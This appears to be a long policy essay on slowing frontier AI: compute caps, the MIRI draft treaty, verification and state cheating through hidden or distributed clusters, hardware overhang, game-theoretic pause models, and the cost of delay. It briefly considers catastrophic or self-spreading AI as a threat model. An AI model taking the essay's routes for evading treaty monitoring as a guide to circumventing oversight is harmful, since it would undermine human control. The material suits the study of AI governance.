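If research continues, governments can keep the same safety margin only by lowering the cap as fast as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after 4.2 years, an amount sixteen H100s can perform in about a week. After 8.4 years the cap would have to be 10²⁰, which a single H100 can reach in little more than a day. The draft treaty warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

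Somebody also has to decide when to lower the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a regular panel of experts, who could lower the cap whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. This would work for published advances, but a developer that kept a much better method secret would not trigger a revision.

A lower cap is harder to enforce, mainly because smaller data centres are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is hiding them. A site with 1,000 looks much like other commercial buildings, and 100 fit into a shipping container. If a dangerous training run took 100,000 H100s today, and the number needed fell threefold each year, it would reach the limit of easy detection in about two years. Tracking new chips and monitoring known data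 centres would remain feasible for longer.

### The agreement MIRI proposes

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI wrote the draft treaty to deal with these problems together. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until governments are confident that it would be safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and could each veto its decisions. The treaty would limit training as follows:

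| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The strict limit is below what some developers already use. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This flexibility is a large advantage over a limit on chips alone, which would reduce the computing power available for both harmless and dangerous uses.

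Rules on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored data centre. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own one. Even if used very efficiently, it would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Consolidation would bring existing chips under control, whereas a limit on new production would leave millions of them unaffected.

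Inspectors would then track new chips from when the processor and memory are made until they are installed in a declared data centre. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth. This would keep any country from building up a large stock, leaving the treaty and training a superintelligence before others could respond.

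Limits on research would keep the thresholds from going out of date. The treaty would restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training spread over many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Without these limits, the formula above would apply, and the treaty would delay advanced AI by a few years at most.

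Monitoring what chips do is the least developed part of the plan. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. For example, meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. A cap that holds for 6.3 years might expire before the meters were in place, and one that holds for three years would. Until the technology is ready, the treaty would rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If those were not enough, owners would have to switch off their chips.

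Its drafters admit that no political will exists for such an agreement, and they propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. They also acknowledge that if the chips are kept, a country that openly broke the treaty could quickly restart large training runs. Destroying the chips would give other countries more time to react, but people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

### Why a trained model is harder to contain

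Governments may not be able to wait until they see a dangerous system before adopting such a plan. Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks what could take away their ability to restrain AI, and identifies 15 ways it could happen. Barnett judges only four of them reversible:

| Rating | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; violators stop fearing punishment |
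| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new production becomes too hard to track; distributed training improves; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics makes a US–China agreement harder |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches make training limits obsolete; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an AI that can operate and spread without people |

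Everything in the last row involves knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips, by contrast, wear out, and governments can seize or buy them. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and something rated "reversible" may still be hard to reverse. A state that refuses inspections could change its mind tomorrow, but it might refuse for decades.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. This makes training much easier to find than use, and it makes a trained model hard to get rid of. The files for the largest openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers store many copies across many chips during training. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, the company might obey, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy survives.

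Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. They would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, and keep watching the developer in case someone had already copied the model's files. If thousands of people had downloaded the model, control might be impossible. Dangerous models include those that can't cause a catastrophe themselves but could do enough AI research to produce a model that can. A government might not recognise the danger of these models in time, because a research assistant looks much less threatening than a weapon.

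Barnett thinks that no clear warning will mark the point of no return and recommends preparing early by tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing ways to monitor chip use. Governments could also encourage small customers to rent chips from large data centres instead of buying them. These measures would not halt AI development, but they would make a later halt more practical.

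### Could a country cheat in secret?

The most serious objection to a treaty is that a government could sign it and continue in secret. Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million of the world's approximately 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government were actively hiding it.

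A site at the top of that range, with 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 13 months. In the earlier example, this would be enough to reach the milestone without any improvement in methods, so one successful secret project could defeat the treaty.

Proponents reply that a project of this size would be hard to hide from every method of detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, although a military reactor might supply that much power without using the public grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site. Inspectors could also check the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms.

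People are probably the best source of information about secret AI projects. Scher points to the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Staff on a secret AI project might also speak up because they feared what they were building. The MIRI treaty would offer them and their families asylum.

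If inspectors tracked all new production, a secret site could not replace its chips as they failed. The danger would be greatest in the first few years, while hidden chips from before the treaty still worked.

The draft's inspection rule is a weak point. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the coalition's executive council agreed unanimously. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, yet no member has ever requested one. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would still watch each other, which may deter violations at the largest sites more than the formal procedure would.

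### Could developers train a model in many small pieces?

Most monitoring plans assume that a large training run happens in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes new methods that need much less communication between chips, so developers can divide a run among distant sites. Such runs are harder to detect, and there may be no single place to shut them down. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, although it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the frontier. Ansari also cites a more general objection from the critic Mueller, who says that computing for AI is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

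Splitting a very large training run across distant sites would not be enough to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Each site would average more than 800 megawatts, far above the minimum size that satellites can detect.

The greater risk comes from clusters small enough to escape the rules. A cluster of 16 H100s needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so two working together could exceed the treaty's limit in about a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 2,000 such clusters for a year and cost about $1 billion, even if no time were lost to slow connections. Hiding 2,000 sites would be difficult, but if training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after about four years 20 clusters would be enough for an equivalent run.

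The MIRI treaty would count chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and would ban research on distributed training. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but warns that a skilled developer might disguise it. Kryś and colleagues point out that export controls would remain relevant, because developers who spread their chips over many places still have to get them.

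### Can governments limit research?

Critics have good reason to doubt that limits on research would work. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of past innovations, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Unlike enriching uranium, testing a new algorithm needs little equipment that would attract attention.

Scher's main reply is that small experiments aren't enough to advance the frontier, because researchers eventually need a big cluster to test their ideas at full scale. Under the treaty, inspectors would monitor nearly all big clusters and could compare the code for each permitted training run with methods known before the treaty. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done illegal research. This check would miss a group that both developed its methods and trained its models in secret, which is another reason hidden data centres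 matter so much.

Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work. The head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Governments could interview such people regularly and notice if several disappeared from public life. Science has also been restricted before. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and in 1975 biologists voluntarily gave up some dangerous experiments with DNA.

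Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising against secret projects. For known AI companies, he prefers software that reviews code automatically and reports only suspected violations. Other ideas on the list are much weaker, such as lie detectors, which have never proved reliable for screening. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify compliance with the limits.

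Secret AI research is easier to prevent when few people have the expertise to do it, but AI systems that can do research would remove much of this advantage. A government could run thousands of copies on a hidden cluster without the risk that human researchers would resign or talk to an inspector. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but it works only on chips that inspectors know about.

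The MIRI draft judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. AI systems have since taken on much more of the practical work of AI research. Governments that adopted the treaty now would therefore probably have to monitor how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which the draft describes as much harder.

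## What happens to AI progress when a restriction ends?

Unlike a limit on chip production, a ban on training large AI models lets unused computing capacity build up, because factories can keep making chips. If the ban lasts two years and the installed stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, developers will have 6.25 times as much compute when it ends as when it began. This unused capacity is called a hardware overhang, and it could let developers make up much of the lost time at once.

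AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses an older definition, in which the world already has enough chips to run many powerful AI systems when someone works out how to build one. The two ideas are related because the chips used to train a model can run copies of it afterwards, a point made in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk. A developer that trained its model after a two-year ban could run 6.25 times as many copies.

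### Two years without training, or two years without chips

If capability depends only on the compute available, a temporary ban on large training runs delays only the milestones that would have been reached during the ban, because chips still arrive on schedule. For example, a milestone might need 15.6 times today's training compute, which developers would normally have in three years. If governments ban large training runs for the first two of those years, developers still reach that milestone on time. A milestone due after one year has to wait for the ban to end, so it comes a year late.

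But researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, so six times as many chips won't make them learn six times as fast. The table shows the delay from a two-year ban on training and research under different assumptions. In the last column, AI companies buy fewer chips during the ban, so the chip stock grows only 1.3-fold a year until the ban ends.

| Milestone due without the ban | Only available compute matters | Research speed rises with the square root of compute | Every research step takes a fixed time | Only compute matters, but chip demand falls |
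|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| After 3 years | None | 8 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| After 6 years | None | 2 months | 24 months | 17 months |

Halting chip production delays progress by less than the length of the halt, because developers can go on training models and improving their methods. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 9-fold over a two-year halt instead of 56-fold. Progress ends up 11 months behind and stays that far behind. A ban that stopped training and work on methods, but let chips accumulate, would leave progress 13 months behind on the same assumptions. Stopping all three would leave it 24 months behind.

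The delays of 11 and 13 months are similar, but capability would grow very differently. Under the production halt, it would rise slowly throughout. After the ban, the first large training run could use 6.25 times as much compute as any before it, with no models trained at the scales in between. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains that such a jump worries people who study AI safety because researchers would have less time to examine the newest models and society would have less time to get used to them.

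### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

AI Impacts searched 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 cost and production records for precedents in which an outside event interrupted a steady trend, the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then moved rapidly back towards the old trend. After examining several hundred graphs, it found no good examples.

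The closest historical case is the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, and it did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, though they never quite reached the old trend. But few people were trying to break the record. With more money at stake, someone might have built a jet car earlier, and there would have been no jump.

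On a graph, progress in optical fibre looks like a pause followed by a rebound, but the pause came from the technology itself, because one new generation of cable needed three changes at once. Prohibition in the United States is a clearer example of a ban that ended. AI Impacts found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so alcohol probably hadn't become much cheaper. Progress in disk drives did not rebound after the Thai floods either, since prices took two years to return to their old level.

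Navies may be a better precedent. Treaties limited the great powers' fleets between the world wars, and a reader of the survey commented that warship tonnage from that period shows a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but none for the other great powers.

The survey is useful evidence against assuming that a jump must follow a pause. It would be stronger if AI Impacts had counted the surveyed technologies that outside forces halted while their main input kept improving. Only those cases test that assumption, and there may have been very few of them.

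### Would anyone keep buying the chips?

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with some genetic engineering experiments after 1975. Investors and talented staff move to other fields. Demand for the input may also fall. This matters a great deal for AI because AI chips used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, whereas record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines. If AI companies stopped buying, chipmakers would have to cut back.

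*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an online essay, argues that a pause would also reduce investment in factories, data centres and research, so developers would face shortages when it ended. A commenter replied that chips would keep improving, and that after three years the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. On recent trends, it would buy only about 2.4 times as much. A large overhang therefore requires companies to keep spending heavily on chips that they can't use for training.

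Companies might well keep buying chips during a pause, because they can use them to serve customers, which already takes about half of OpenAI's compute. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their compute for outside customers during a pause. They would keep their revenue and their reason to buy chips, so such a pause could create a large overhang. A ban on using AI would create a much smaller overhang but harm the public far more.

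### How growing chip stocks could undermine an agreement

A pause also has to last until its planned end. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later in the pause can improve its AI faster. Gan calculates how long both countries would still have reason to comply.

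The model measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero is the Automated Coder, and 1 is an AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed the leader gets from one to the other in 18 months. Its capability rises at

speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where K is the country's compute and x is the share it spends on making AI more capable. φ (phi) represents the help that AI systems give to research, which grows tenfold between 0 and 1. ε (epsilon) is the research elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research compute rises by 1%. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months.

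The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap narrows, so the last part of its progress comes mostly from its own research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

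After both countries have paused for two years, the gap between them is unchanged, but each has 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. If the follower then began cheating, it would catch up in 5.74 months, so the leader would have only that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan combines this with a game in which each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, while the one that waited gets 0.6. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the two countries go back to racing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

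m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Each country loses 27 × m to monitoring and gains 1.5 from avoiding a race. Neither will accept a loss larger than the gain, so m cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. At that rate, w must be at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (limit 0.0556) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
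| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The agreement can hold through month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold through month 31.8. After that, a country that cheated could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

Even an agreement that "can hold" may not be very safe. If monitoring is only just strong enough to make compliance worthwhile, inspectors have a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

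### Which of Gan's numbers are assumed?

Gan takes the 18-month period, the follower's six-month lag and its 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The growth of compute, the research elasticity, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are Gan's own assumptions. So is a fixed window of 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. Gan then chooses the diffusion rate that makes the lag and catch-up time come out right, so the 81% share is not a measurement either. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a good deal:

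| Changed assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader takes two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as its compute grew | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
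| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, well above the recent rate. If it grows 2.5-fold a year instead, with the same initial lag and catch-up time, Gan's equations give roughly month 27.

In the game, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the top of the scale first. If only reaching the top first mattered, the follower would have much less to gain from cheating.

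The dates are therefore only illustrative. The more reliable result is that compute growth leaves less time to respond even when neither country's AI has improved, so inspectors who monitored only AI capabilities would miss the growing danger.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents a detailed plan for such an agreement, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't stop it for good, which explains why the plan includes a restart.

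A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's basic example, but Plan A has protections that the example lacks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, audited sites would hold 98.5% of all chips, and auditors in the factories would direct new chips there. The follower in Gan's example can cheat with its whole research programme. If it could use only the 1.5% of its chips outside audited sites, it would do research at about an eighth of the speed. Under Gan's equations, there would then be enough time to respond until about month 55, close to the five years Plan A needs.

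Plan A would also limit the growth of compute. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo describes a cap-and-trade system, in which countries and companies trade permits under a total limit. The six years between the agreement and the pause would also help, because some of the chip-based meters that Ansari describes might be in place by 2035 and could make monitoring cheaper.

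Other differences count against Plan A. Gan's pause begins at the Automated Coder, while Plan A's begins when AI is already as good as the best experts. At that level, AI systems would make research ten times as fast for the same compute, so anyone who cheated would close the same gap much sooner. Kokotajlo also says the pause could continue past 2040 if researchers had not yet learned to make superintelligence safe, which would leave still more time for the agreement to fail.

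### Waiting 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a much shorter delay. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. A second essay, on 30 November, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a regulator could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

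Little overhang can build up in 90 days, because compute that grows 2.5-fold a year increases by only about 25% in that time. In Gan's model, a 90-day pause would cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 11. If developers had to wait 90 days before each of four generations of models, the delays would add up to a year at most. The real delay would probably be shorter, because staff could continue their research with older models and start preparing the next generation while they waited.

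Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* calls these checkpoints. They have no fixed length, so they could cause a much larger overhang than the 90-day wait. A company held at a checkpoint for a year could have 2.5 times as many chips by the end.

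A rule that binds only the leading country can also shrink its lead. The AI Futures Project has suggested a longer wait, with developers using only models at least nine months old for AI research. When Gan simulates such a rule while the follower keeps racing, the leader's margin falls until the follower could catch up in 3.9 months. Amodei would combine his rules with export controls on chips. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds only a month and a half to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion from the leader adds almost three months. Better protection against copying may therefore matter more than further chip controls.

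Amodei still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this objection seems to be about a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

### Limiting research compute while the total grows

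*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would publish how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They hope governments would use that time to agree on something more durable.

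A cap on the share of compute used for capability research would weaken as chip stocks grew. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute for this research. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 15% of the total after 19 months would equal the amount it uses for research now. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same weakness over the 18-month period from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens that period by only about four months, because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

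### Would limits on chip production steady these plans?

Stopping the growth of compute would make most of these measures more effective. In Gan's equations, the 18-month period would last about 32 months if the stock of chips were fixed, and halving the research share would then add 13 months instead of four. Under the agreement between countries, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, and a longer pause would no longer shorten that time.

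Production wouldn't have to stop completely. With Gan's other assumptions unchanged, compute could grow about 1.6-fold a year during a five-year pause and still leave the leader enough time to respond when the pause ended. The limit would have to apply to both countries. If it applied only to the follower, the follower's government would have good reason to fear that the leader would cheat.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) points out that the concentrated supply chain would give governments leverage to enforce such a limit. Ordinary computers could become a loophole, however. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that under Plan A, governments might have to cap production of consumer chips or require designs unsuitable for training AI if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

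Compute would also increase more gradually after a limit on the chip supply ended than after a ban on training alone. If chips last five years, replacing old ones takes a fifth of the stock each year, which is about a third of what factories make when the stock is growing 2.5-fold annually. The remaining capacity would stand idle or make other products during the limit. If factories returned to full output as soon as the limit ended, the stock would grow about 1.4-fold in the first year. After a two-year ban on training alone, developers would immediately have 6.25 times as much compute as when the ban began.

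Better software could still undo much of the benefit. The AI Futures Project warns that people would keep finding more efficient ways to run AI models during a pause. Once AI systems do most AI research, these gains would help anyone violating the pause in much the same way as owning more chips. If efficiency tripled each year, the time available to respond to a violation could shrink about as fast as if the chip stock were growing at its present rate, even if factories made no new chips. A long pause would therefore also need limits on research, like those in the MIRI treaty.

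## When is delay worth its cost?

Delaying advanced AI has an opportunity cost even if nothing goes wrong, because people wait longer for any benefits it would bring. A delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough to outweigh that loss, and time alone reduces the danger very little.

### The case for waiting and the case against it

People who favour delay mostly want more time for safety research. Dario Amodei thinks slower progress could allow a year or two for testing AI systems, studying what happens inside them and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban with no end date, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Larsen and Dean also want time to negotiate a lasting agreement.

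It is less clear how much society would learn in that time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites economists who find that gradual adoption makes sense if society learns about a technology's risks over time, and another economist who finds that faster adoption usually makes sense if people learn by using the technology. In that case, lawmakers would learn little about how to regulate the next AI systems during a year without new ones.

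Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help prevent wars and engineered epidemics. Waiting leaves those dangers in place, along with the misuse of existing AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

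### What would a one-year delay have to achieve?

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of everyone now alive. Suppose advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths if it worked, and would kill everyone if it went wrong. A one-year delay would then let about 0.75% of the population die, while each percentage point cut from the chance of catastrophe would save 1% of the population on average. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save lives on net if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

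This assumes that every life counts equally and that the risk was small to begin with. It doesn't assume that cures would arrive immediately. If they came ten years after the AI, a one-year delay would still postpone them by a year. Other assumptions matter more:

| Changed assumption | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| The risk of catastrophe is 50% without the delay | 0.4 |
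| AI has only a 50% chance of bringing the cures | 0.4 |
| AI gives each dying person 5 more years, while a catastrophe costs the average person 40 | 0.09 |
| Only a healthy 20-year-old's survival counts | 0.07 |
| Only the survival of someone with a 10% chance of dying that year counts | 10 |
| Future people count too, and humanity would last another 10,000 years at its present size | 0.008 |

A high initial risk lowers the requirement because many people who die while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. The requirement also varies greatly with a person's health. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay for society.

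Doubts about the medical benefits also lower the risk worth taking. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching immediately then gives them a longer expected life than never launching if the risk of universal death is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

### What changes when future people count?

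Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts everyone who could ever live and concludes that safety matters more than speed. By his most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so losing a few years at the start matters far less than losing the whole future. He calculates that reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about one in a billion.

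That conclusion relies on adding up the welfare of all future people without discounting the distant future much. Many people reject that approach, but the argument doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. Even 10,000 more years of ordinary human history would reduce the requirement about a hundredfold, as the last row of the table shows.

Even counting future people, not every delay is worthwhile, because humanity could die out from another cause in the meantime. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and advanced AI would remove them, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

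The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people. The 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, and Bostrom says in the preface to the online version that he left out an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour reaching advanced AI quickly in many of his scenarios, but he also favours a pause before full release and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

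### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's basic timing model sets the risk of dying before the launch against the risk that the launch goes wrong. If p is the risk of catastrophe today and safety research reduces it at a steady rate r, the best wait is

years = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%, which gives these results:

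| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research is fairly slow but still useful. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

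The 2.5% death rate makes waiting look worse than it is because it overstates the risk of dying over the next few years. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40, but most people alive today are too young to face a risk that high. With the actual rate of 0.75%, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but the change shows how much the result depends on the assumed death rate.

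In the model, a person who cares less about the distant future usually has reason to wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that any wait is a great loss. Better medicine without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay might do less harm than a 10-year delay would at today's death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

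Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs similar dangers and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He worries that selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, because a company could respond to a safer method by launching sooner.

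### What the time is used for

These models simply assume that waiting makes AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how that happens during the period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms the top human experts. A company divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At any moment, the rate at which a catastrophe could occur is

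danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having the current model in use, k is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and S is safety knowledge. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so it does nothing about the danger of the steps themselves and prolongs exposure to each model. It helps only if S grows enough in the extra time.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger, so Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the chance of catastrophe is 75% without restrictions and about 40% with strict safety rules. Gan treats those rules as a one-year pause at the start, and infers that a month of safety research using 5% of a company's compute removes 8.3% of all later danger. Half of this progress needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so devoting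 all compute to safety makes progress only 2.7 times as fast as devoting 5%.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe under six rules. Each rule except the safety minimum delays some milestone by a year. The last column assumes safety research is a quarter as productive.

| Rule | Baseline productivity | A quarter of that |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16% | 60% |
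| Pause capability research and use its compute for safety | 20% | 54% |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | 46% | 68% |
| Pause all research and use its compute for customers | 63% | 69% |
| Slow down whenever danger reaches a fixed limit | 65% | 99.5% |
| Use only older AI models for research | 68% | 87% |

A year of delay can therefore remove most of the danger or add to it. When safety research is weak, the last two rules raise the chance of catastrophe because they slow progress late, when the models in use are already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares would also raise that chance, by 5 percentage points.

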